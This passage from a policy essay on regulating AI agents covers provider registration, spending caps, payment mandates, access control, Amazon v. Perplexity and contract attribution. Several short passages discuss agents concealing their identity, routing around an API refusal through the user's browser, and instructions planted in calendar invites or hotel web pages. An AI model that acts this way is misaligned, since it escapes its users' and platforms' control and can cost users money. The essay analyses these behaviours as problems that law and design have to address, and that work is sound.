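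The draft establishes who is responsible for an agent more firmly than it establishes anything else about the agent. The FTC would register providers, not individual agents or running copies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 180 days to identify or write standards for showing an agent's identity, the limits of its authority and any withdrawal in real time. Otsuka and colleagues consider several of these problems unsolved, so the deadline looks optimistic. Deregistration is also imprecise, since it shuts out all of a provider's agents when only one version may be faulty.

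Hadfield's off-switch requires people to check registrations, but under the draft a platform "may" refuse an unregistered agent and has no duty to. The provider would break the law by using the interface, but a platform that profited from the agent's orders could still let it in. Replacing "may" with "shall" would fix this, though it would make platforms liable for mistaken checks.

Senator Mark Warner proposed the bill to complement model regulation. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require frontier models to undergo tests led by the National Security Agency before release, and would create a registry of those models. The pairing resembles Hadfield's, but the summary from Warner's office, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), describes a public model registry and mentions no duty on buyers to consult it.

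### Agents that look like people

Registration is required only to use the special interface. An agent that controls the user's browser logs in to the ordinary website as the user, so it appears to the platform to be a customer. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address such agents, which have already led to litigation over access to computer systems.

The gap may extend to the duties. To count as a "custodial user agent" under the draft, an agent must also deal with platforms in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Under a literal reading, an agent that conceals itself is not a custodial user agent and owes its user none of the duties. Operator worked through a browser, so the claim that Fowler's egg order would have breached the duty to follow directions depends on a generous reading of "transparent". A safer draft would define agents by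 what they do and make transparency one of their duties.

Honest providers could meet such a duty by having their software identify itself on every site, but platforms would still have to detect agents from other providers. HUMAN Security sells a product that classifies visitors as authorised agents or malicious bots based on their origin and delegated authority, but it can be wrong. A platform might mistake a person who types with assistive software for an agent, or an agent that pauses between clicks for a person. For high-risk actions, a platform could ask for proof that a person is present, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone. This would stop an agent from completing the action alone, and the platform wouldn't have to determine whether the visitor is an agent.

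### Agents at home and agents in crowds

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a person can run an agent at home with no company behind it. Under Warner's draft, people who operate an agent for themselves count as its provider and must register with the FTC to use the interface. Most of the duties then make little sense, because they protect users from providers, and here the user is the provider. The FTC could keep the burden small with a short form, but letting the agent use the browser would be even easier.

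Even so, this case shows an advantage of registering agents over regulating models. A platform can check an agent's credential and refuse it access without the developer's help, whether the model runs in a data centre or on a home computer. Hadfield's model registry is less certain to work here. If a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it internally, there is no seller whose service the government could suspend. Hadfield leaves open whether the law should require a registration check in that situation.

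The platform cannot easily learn which model the home agent runs. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. But someone who controls the computer could report the original model's hash while running an altered version, unless the hardware verifies what is running. An honest hobbyist who retrained the model every week would also need a new identity every week. These problems make a rule that depends on how the agent was trained hard to enforce at the platform, but they affect a rule on what the agent may buy much less.

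The draft lets a platform set a threshold for each agent's requests, but an operator could stay under it by splitting a million requests among a thousand agents, so that each makes only a thousand. The draft partly addresses this by also letting platforms set usage limits for providers, which would count all of a provider's agents together.

The operator would then register as a thousand providers. Self-attestation makes this easy, particularly since any individual may register. The FTC could verify each applicant's legal identity and link the registrations that belong to one person or company. That would stop an operator from registering repeatedly under one identity, but the operator could still use stolen identities or pay real people to register. A substantial fee would also discourage mass registration, but hobbyists would have to pay it too.

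### What the other party needs to know

Verified names seriously reduce privacy. If every agent carried an identifier linked to a legal name, websites could recognise the same person across visits and combine their records of that person, including searches that people now make anonymously. Chan and colleagues discussed the risks of eroding privacy and concentrating power when they proposed agent identifiers in 2024. Warner's draft forbids agents from profiling their users but does not similarly limit what platforms do with the identifiers they receive.

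Supporters of identifiers can reply that an agent need not disclose everything in its credential. The hotel has to know that someone is responsible for the agent and that the agent's permission covers a $280 room, but it can establish both without the traveller's name. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method described by Otsuka and colleagues, can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could use one to prove that it has a valid registration and a high enough spending limit while keeping the name and the exact limit private. It can also present its credential in a form that prevents two websites from telling that they were shown the same one.

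Complete anonymity would let one operator pose as a thousand, because a platform could not tell which visits came from the same operator. A credential could instead give each operator a different pseudonym on each platform and keep it the same on every visit. The platform could then limit or block a troublesome operator, but two platforms could not link their records of that operator.

Someone must still be able to recover the name when an agent does harm, or Hadfield's claimant would again have nobody to sue. The registry or the credential's issuer could hold the name and release it under a court order. The law would have to specify who may apply, what evidence they need, and how long the holder must keep the name on record. A list of who runs which agents would attract hackers and investigators, so spreading it across several issuers may be safer than giving it all to one agency.

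Replacing the user's name with a pseudonym would add little privacy for many purchases. A hotel, for example, will ask for the guest's name at check-in anyway. The gain would be larger when an agent only reads, such as when it compares prices or looks up symptoms. A rule for such agents could require only a pseudonym, to control traffic.

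## Limiting what an agent can spend

Payments are among the easiest agent actions to limit, because most pass through a bank or card company that can refuse them. Such a company is an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software can check an action and stop it. American securities regulators have required similar checks on automated trading for more than a decade. These checks can fail, as in 2012, when a brokerage lost hundreds of millions of dollars despite having a limit in place.

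### The available limits

A cap per payment blocks any payment above a set amount, and the bank can enforce it by checking each payment on its own. Visa already offers businesses a card control that does this for online purchases. A cumulative cap limits the total over a day or a month. An agent cannot avoid it by splitting a purchase, but someone has to keep a running total. A frequency cap limits how many payments an agent makes in a given period, which is most useful against software stuck in a loop. British bank customers can already combine these limits. According to TrueLayer's *VRP integration checklist*, a customer who sets up a variable recurring payment approves maximum amounts and a frequency once, and every later payment has to stay within them.

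A list of permitted payees limits where the money can go. It protects well against theft, because an attacker who takes over an agent can pay only those on the list, such as the user's electricity company, and so gains little. But it also stops the agent from buying from a cheaper shop that isn't listed. Adding payees can also raise the total an agent may spend. At Dakota, a payments company, each payee can have a separate budget, so a new payee can add to the total. Dakota therefore lets users add a payee only if the rule also caps the overall amount or number of payments.

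A delay before the money moves gives the user time to cancel a payment. It suits a transfer to a new supplier better than a taxi fare. A bank can also ask the user to approve any payment above a threshold. Both limits work only if the user reads the notifications.

Operator's egg order would have passed most of these checks because it was a small, single payment to a shop where Fowler had an account. Caps limit how much money a mistake can cost, but they don't block unwanted purchases that fall below the limit. Only a delay or a very low approval threshold would have given Fowler a chance to refuse the order.

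### Carrying the user's permission to the bank

A bank can enforce the user's own limits only if it knows them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, passes them on in "mandates", which are digital statements of what the user has authorised. Mandates are signed so that tampering can be detected. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available and will spend no more than $1,000.

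The agent first repeats back what it thinks the user wants, and the user approves this on a separate screen, for example with a fingerprint. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits language models from running this screen, because the agent might be the attacker. The approval creates two "open" mandates, one describing what the agent may buy and the other limiting how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

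When tickets become available, the merchant signs the proposed order, and the agent signs two "closed" mandates for exactly that order. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the card details) and sometimes to the card network. They check the payment against each of the user's limits, and the credential provider releases the card details only if the payment passes. The merchant checks the order against the other mandate. The user's bank then decides whether to approve the payment, as it would for any other. Any of these companies can ask the user to confirm the purchase.

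AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints, including a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, a frequency, a list of payees and a range of dates. The agent must get the user's approval for any payment above the limit on each payment, so that limit has much the same effect as an approval threshold, which is not one of the eight.

AP2's definitions of its spending limits are not yet precise enough for a law to adopt. The maximum payment is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but one example gives 100.50. The budget has no stated unit, so its example of 1000.00 could mean $1,000 or $10. AP2 also instructs the agent not to use one open mandate for several different orders, but a bank should not rely on that instruction, since the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker.

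Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a similar chain of signatures. The company's chief digital officer presented the scheme in March as joint work with Google (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The card provider gives the user a credential that lasts about a year. The user then signs limits on what the agent may buy, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from one shop, and these limits last from one to 30 days. The agent signs the final purchase in two parts, the payment for the card network to see and the order for the merchant to see, and both expire after about five minutes. Software enforces the amount and the payee, but details such as brand, colour and size are only for information, so an agent could buy the wrong racket for $280 and still pass the checks.

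In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service that lets programs pay each other quickly, sometimes in fractions of a cent. Businesses set spending limits, which software enforces. Mastercard gives the example of a coffee shop that approves a budget for an agent to build its website. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, records the approval. The agent pays suppliers with vouchers, which they later redeem in batches. Mastercard does not explain how the system stops the agent from issuing more vouchers than the budget covers before the suppliers redeem them.

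Neither protocol is a finished standard. Verifiable Intent was a draft, version 0.1, in April 2026. That month the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for logging in, announced that it was working on common specifications that would draw on both. According to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, its payments group is still developing them. Both protocols produce evidence for disputes but don't specify who bears the loss from a mistaken payment. They also don't constrain an agent that pays with a card saved on a shop's website, as Operator did, because the bank receives no mandate.

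### Checks before an order reaches the market

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to broker-dealers, the licensed firms that connect investors to American stock exchanges, whether they trade with their own money, trade for customers, or let customers place orders through their connection.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the rule requires. A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed preset total credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The broker sets the limits. The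 rule works much like an action rule, since an order over the limit should not reach the market whether a clerk or a program produced it.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. Power Peg was designed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg.

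On the morning of 1 August, the faulty code processed 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders to the market after those had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted trades piled up, but it had not connected that limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. Staff monitored the firm's positions with a tool that sent no alerts, did not display Knight's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Knight also checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, but the fault was in SMARS itself, and Knight had no adequate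 check on the orders it sent out.

Knight's staff did not make up for the missing controls. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had been in force for a year before the failure, and Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that they complied. Its case is a warning about the self-attestation that Senator Warner's draft would accept from agent providers.

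A law on agent spending should therefore require limits that automatically block payments at the last point before the money leaves. Knight lacked the controls that the market access rule required, so the case does not show how well the rule works when firms obey it. But the SEC's account strongly suggests that the losses would have been smaller if the $2 million limit had automatically shut off the router.

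### One person with fifty agents

Suppose a law caps spending by agents at $1,000 a day. A person who runs 50 agents could spend $50,000 a day if the cap applies to each agent, but only $1,000 if it applies to the person. The market access rule falls between the two because each broker sets a limit for each of its customers, so a customer with five brokers has five limits. Under a similar rule for banks, someone whose agents used accounts at five banks could spend $5,000 a day.

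| The cap attaches to | Daily maximum for 50 agents | What each bank must know |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | $50,000 | Which agent is paying, and what it has spent that day |
| Each customer at each bank | $5,000 with five banks | Which agents act for the customer, and what they have spent through this bank |
| Each person | $1,000 | The same, plus what the person's agents have spent through every other bank |

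Current payment schemes are closest to a per-agent cap. AP2 sets a separate budget for each mandate and doesn't limit their total, so a user who signs 50 mandates of $1,000 has authorised $50,000. Visa similarly issues payment credentials that work for only one agent. Separate caps are a reasonable way to protect users, who can decide for themselves how much to risk, but a less reasonable way to limit fraud or damage to others, because the person they are meant to restrain could raise the total by starting another agent.

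To apply the cap to a person, a bank has to know when an agent is paying. Otherwise it will miss the agent's payments or count the customer's own shopping toward the cap. It also needs reliable identification to link all of a person's agents to that person, and a running total that is correct at the moment of each payment. Suppose the cap is $1,000, the person's agents have spent $400, and two of them each try to pay $500 at the same instant through different banks. Each bank sees $600 left and approves, which brings the total to $1,400.

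*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an experimental draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how to enforce a spending limit by reserving money before paying. If an agent has $600 and its first request reserves $500, the system refuses a second request for more than the remaining $100. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the money still counts as spent. An agent that delegates work hands over part of its own budget rather than creating a new one. The limit applies to the agent's total spending only if every company that can approve a payment uses the same record. Otherwise, Schrock notes, it applies to each company separately.

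No single bank has such a record for all of a person's accounts. Creating one would require either a central register of what people's agents spend or a service that tells a bank only whether a payment fits under the cap. The second design reveals less to the banks, but whoever runs the service still learns a great deal. If the service failed, banks would have to either block every agent or ignore the cap. A limit for each customer at each bank avoids these problems and needs only records that a bank can keep itself. It is probably the better rule for most purposes, though someone who wants to spend more could open accounts at other banks.

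### Where trading differs

The trading precedent applies well to card payments and bank transfers, because a licensed company processes them and can refuse a payment without help from the model's developer.

The Knight precedent covers software development as well as checks on orders. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate procedures for installing new code or dealing with old code on its servers, and Knight had to hire a consultant to review how it developed software. Knight controlled both the trading program and the connection to the market, so it could fix both. A business that runs an agent on another company's model can test its own settings and limits, but it cannot correct a fault in the model. A regulator that wanted an equivalent software review for such an agent would have to place part of the duty on the model's developer.

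Cryptocurrency causes a more basic problem because anyone who holds a wallet's private key, including an agent, can send money from it without a bank's approval. Wallets can have their own limits. MetaMask's Agent Wallet, for example, uses permissions set in advance, according to The Block's *Mastercard unveils Agent Pay for Machines to support autonomous AI transactions*. But in a forum discussion of *ERC-8312*, a proposed standard for limiting agents' actions on the Ethereum blockchain, one participant distinguishes between a meter that rejects payments over the limit and the mechanism that forces payments through it. An agent that also has a key that bypasses the meter can exceed the limit.

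A careful user can avoid this by putting the money in a smart contract that pays out only within the limit, but users who want no limit can choose a wallet without one. Regulators could still cap transfers from bank accounts to an agent's wallet, though the cap would not cover money the agent earned or received in cryptocurrency. Payments through Mastercard's new service are easier to control, even when they settle in stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency), because Mastercard remains an intermediary.

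An agent can also commit its user to future payments. If it signs a two-year contract at $90 a month, a daily cap on payments counts only the first $90 of the $2,160 commitment that day. Some of Knight's position limits had a similar gap because they excluded orders that Knight had sent but the market had not yet filled. A law could require the whole commitment to count against the cap on the day the agent makes it, but the bank would need to know about the contract, and today it usually sees only the payments.

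Other losses involve no outgoing payment. An agent might sell a car for half its value, delete a company's customer records or email a takeover plan to the target. A bank cannot prevent these actions, so whoever controls the system the agent is using has to check them.

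## Limiting which computer systems an agent can enter

An agent can read a calendar or delete a customer database only if the computer that holds it accepts the agent's requests. Access control is the set of checks that determines which requests get through. These checks can stop harms that a bank never sees. They also let a system's owner shut out agents for reasons that have little to do with safety. Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over the limits of that power.

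### An agent that reads a calendar

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to find two free hours next week. The agent needs to see the consultant's calendar, which another company hosts. If the agent had the consultant's password, it could do everything the consultant can, so the calendar company instead shows the consultant a page asking whether the agent may view events. If the consultant agrees, the company issues the agent a token like the one the traveller's agent showed the hotel. This token lets the agent read the calendar but not change it, and it expires after an hour.

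The agent sends the token with each request to the calendar's API (application programming interface), a set of fixed request formats that let one program use another. The calendar's software checks the token and returns the events.

Next, the consultant tells the agent to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The agent sends a request to change the event, and the calendar returns an error because the token only allows reading. The agent can then ask for wider permission, which the consultant must approve on a second page. Until the consultant approves, no request made with the old token will move the meeting, even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

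The calendar company's permission settings determine what the new token allows. If the company offers only a general permission to change events, a consultant who wants the agent to move one meeting must also let it delete next year's appointments. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for such tokens, does not map its permissions to what agents can do. A law requiring deployers to request the least permission they need would therefore achieve little unless the companies that host calendars, files and email also had to offer narrow permissions. For the consultant, a narrow permission might allow the agent to change one event, once, within ten minutes.

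An agent that controls the consultant's browser could itself click "Allow" on the approval page, so the company should send the approval request to the consultant's phone instead.

Read-only access also carries risks. A calendar shows who is meeting whom, and an attacker can plant instructions in it by sending an invitation. Companies can also limit how many requests an agent makes in a given time. A rate limit keeps a faulty agent from slowing the service for others, but it does less to stop copying. At 60 requests a minute, with one event per request, an agent could copy a calendar of 5,000 events in under an hour and a half.

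### Interfaces in place of penalties

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals with a similar problem. An employer's instructions never cover everything, so the law gives a human agent implied authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the employer would want. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier, although other services cost $100 and $75. Given the urgency and the lack of further instructions, the choice is probably within the assistant's authority. A human agent who exceeds that authority may lose pay or face a lawsuit.

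The threat of a lawsuit does not deter software, so Deven Desai, who teaches business law, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, use agency law to identify harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. They rely mainly on APIs. The owner of an API can require the agent to identify the buyer and prove that the buyer can pay, and can reject any request that does not do both. A seller dealing with a human agent often has to take the agent's word for these things. Desai and Riedl conclude that interfaces may constrain software more tightly than the law constrains people.

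They illustrate this with Marla, a historian who asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs keep raising their prices in response to each other. It places the order, the shop's API contacts the card company's API, and the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. The limit stops the purchase even though nobody anticipated this particular mistake.

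The example offers only limited reassurance. The card company enforced its own limit, so an unwanted $3,000 book might still have gone through. Marla could dispute the charge afterwards, but that would not have stopped the agent from making the purchase. An API can enforce a price ceiling, but it cannot judge whether paying $150 for a courier was reasonable, which is the kind of question implied authority exists to answer. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to follow a duty of loyalty to the user, which places enforcement in the model as well as the interface.

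A larger difficulty is that limits on an API do not restrain an agent that can reach the same system another way. Desai and Riedl claim that an agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation. That is true of an agent that needs the seller's API, but Operator bought its eggs through an ordinary website. After the API rejected the request to move the meeting, the consultant's agent could have opened the calendar's website, where the consultant was already logged in, and moved the meeting there. Desai and Riedl themselves describe OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute any command the user could type.

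### Unauthorised access when nobody chose it

Computer misuse law covers every way into a system, but legislators wrote it for human intruders. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Smith, 2026) sets out what a private claimant must prove under the CFAA's provision on obtaining information. Britain's equivalent is section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

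| | CFAA, provision on obtaining information | Computer Misuse Act, section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Accessing a computer and obtaining information from it | Making a computer perform any function in order to gain or enable access, even if the attempt fails |
| Lack of permission | Access without authorisation, or beyond it | No consent from someone entitled to control that kind of access |
| State of mind | The access must be intentional | Intent to gain or enable access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised |
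| Private claim | Yes, for losses of at least $5,000 in a year | None under the Act |

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a supplier's latest price list. The list is behind a login, and the agent gets in with a password it finds in an old email. The buyer intended to obtain the list, but neither intended nor knew that the agent would enter someone else's account. The agent's developer knew nothing about the request. Smith reads "whoever" in the American statute to mean a person, so the agent cannot be the offender. A prosecutor in either country would struggle to find anyone who had committed the offence.

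The British Act is wider in one respect, because the intent need not concern any particular computer. An operator who tells an agent to break in wherever it can is therefore guilty even without choosing a target. But the prosecutor must still prove that the operator knew the access was unauthorised. A separate offence applies to people who are reckless about damaging a computer's operation, but they too must know that they had no authority to act. Neither offence covers a well-meaning person who gave an agent too much freedom, even if the agent then broke into another company's systems, as some agents did in 2026.

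Legislators could remove the mental element, but this would criminalize people whose agents followed the wrong link. A civil rule on agents' actions would be more proportionate. It could forbid an agent from using credentials that nobody gave it, and from trying another route after a system has refused it. An investigator would need to show only the refusal and the later entry. If the calendar refused its request, the consultant's agent would have to ask for permission instead of switching to the browser. However, a system may refuse an agent something its user is entitled to do.

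### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Like other browsers, Comet runs on the user's computer, but it also has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity had agreed about a year before the lawsuit to stop using its agents there, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but started again with Comet. A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short label, the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have shown when the Assistant was active and so allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon's complaint, as summarised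 in JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, alleges that Comet misrepresented itself as Google Chrome. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian statute. It argued that a customer's permission was not enough, because the servers were Amazon's and Amazon had refused. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit had held a company called Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. Amazon also argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its actions are Perplexity's.

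Perplexity replied that its own computers never contacted Amazon's servers, so only its users had entered them. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It also argued that any intent behind the Assistant's actions was the user's. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports the broader position Perplexity took outside court, that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

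In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court indicated that the case was close but sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from the store. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August.

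Smith, writing for the three-judge panel, reasoned that the user enters Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but that alone does not mean it enters them. Courts also resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed its own customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. In Power Ventures, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and discussed only whether the company was authorised to do so, so that case did not settle the matter.

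The panel therefore never decided whether a user's permission outweighs a platform's refusal. Its reasoning also depends heavily on where the software runs. A company that ran the browser on its own servers might well lose, even if its agent bought the same product for the same customer. Perplexity would probably find this argument harder to make under Britain's Act, which requires only that someone make a computer perform a function in order to enable access. Perplexity's servers did perform one. The dispute there would more likely depend on whose consent counts and what Perplexity knew after Amazon's warnings.

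Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or under the CFAA if it controlled the Assistant more closely, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. The complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case was then back before the district court, which had not yet ruled on the complaint.

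### Who may keep an agent out

Amazon can block an agent it detects without a court order. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta says users' passwords go into secure storage and Muse cannot see them.

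These security worries are reasonable. If an agent does not identify itself, a platform cannot trace a fault to whoever runs it, and a company that stores many customers' passwords is an obvious target for thieves. Platforms also have an ordinary interest in choosing whom they do business with, and a small shop may be unable to afford the traffic from agents.

Users have an interest in choosing an agent that works for them, including one that ignores advertisements and compares prices elsewhere. Such an agent threatens a platform's income. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue because targeted advertising does not work on software. Amazon disputes that this is its motive for restricting outside agents, but it has also made a commercial objection, telling reporters that they bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages. Amazon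 has its own agents too. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that Amazon made Alexa for Shopping the default in its search bar in May 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes another, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app.

One way to tell a security rule from a barrier to competitors is to ask whether an outside agent could satisfy it. An agent can identify itself if a platform objects that it is hiding, and can use a limited token if the platform objects to its use of passwords. But Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. A regulator could also ask whether the platform's own agents meet the same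 conditions when they visit other shops. Desai and Riedl cite a January 2026 CNBC report about online retailers that objected to an Amazon shopping tool scraping their websites.

Smith called Amazon's evidence on security weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Amazon also argued that the Assistant could harm its reputation with customers because it might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who use the Assistant have accepted that risk. The case suggests that a platform should have to support its security claims before it excludes every outside agent, although it was at an early stage and concerned one product, so it does not establish that shopping agents are safe. Amazon's demand for identification is easy to defend as a security rule, but its refusal to admit Muse on any terms looks more like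 an attempt to protect its own position.

On its own, a duty to identify agents could make this worse. Large platforms would block the agents that identified themselves, while disguised agents carried on shopping. Perplexity's choice of label shows that the incentive to hide is already strong. A right of access alone would leave platforms unable to limit or investigate agents they cannot recognise. The two rules belong together, as in Senator Warner's draft, which gives registered agents access to the largest platforms. Smaller sites could still refuse agents, since their customers can more easily shop elsewhere.

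A rule that agents must stop when a system rejects their request would need the same distinction. Every agent should stop if the calendar rejects a change because the consultant never granted permission to edit events. But if a large platform blocks a visitor only because it is an agent, the rule should not turn that commercial preference into a legal prohibition. An ordinary "forbidden" error need not include a reason, so software can't use it to tell these cases apart. The law would therefore also have to require systems to give the reason for a rejection.

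## Deciding who is bound by an agent's contracts and who pays for its harms

An agent can stay within its spending cap, use only the access its user gave it, and still book the wrong hotel. American states have recognised contracts made by software for about 25 years, so the user will usually owe the hotel the money. It is less certain whether the user can recover that money from the company behind the agent, or whether a stranger harmed by an agent can recover damages.

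### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat a program as its user's tool. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, although their comments acknowledge that programs might one day act autonomously.

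Under section 10, a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site offered no chance to correct it. The customer must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. This rule covers a person's slip when dealing with somebody else's software. Section 10 leaves mistakes made by a customer's own agent to the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, a person who alone made the mistake can rarely escape a contract unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

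The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can choose to enact. Its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2024, deals more explicitly with unexpected outcomes. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL says nobody can deny attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

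Article 8 limits this rule. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. For example, a seller that notices a buyer's agent ordering 4,000 chairs for a six-person office cannot hold the buyer to the order.

When software handles both sides of a sale, it is hard to say what either side knew, as a Singapore case shows. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to automated trades in which B2C2, a trading firm, sold one currency at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, B2C2 sued, and in 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, because the program did only what the programmer had written, and found no plan to exploit other people's mistakes. This test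 suits a trading program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer decided how that agent would respond to an absurd price.

Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms written for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. The institute adopted separate model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Consumers need their own rules because they rarely negotiate. Without such rules, a hotel chain could use its standard terms to make every guest responsible for anything done through the guest's account.

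### A good hotel at $600 a night

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to "book a good hotel" in Chicago for two nights. The traveller usually pays about $200 a night but doesn't mention this. The agent books a non-refundable room at a hotel with excellent reviews for $600 a night, the hotel's normal price. The bill is $1,200 instead of the $400 the traveller expected.

Under UETA the traveller almost certainly owes the $1,200. The agent formed the contract, the traveller made no typing error, and the hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake. The result is the same under the Model Law, because Article 7 attributes the booking to the traveller. Article 8 would help only if the traveller could not have expected the booking and the hotel should have known that.

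The hotel would lose its protection if the agent had also sent a signed record of the traveller's limits, like the mandates in Google's payments protocol. A hotel that received a limit of $250 a night and accepted a booking at $600 could hardly claim it had no reason to know that the agent was exceeding its authority. The record therefore helps the traveller even if no bank or shop checks it before the payment goes through. The hotel would also lose its protection if it had planted text on its website telling visiting agents to choose the most expensive room.

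### Limits on what an agent may sign

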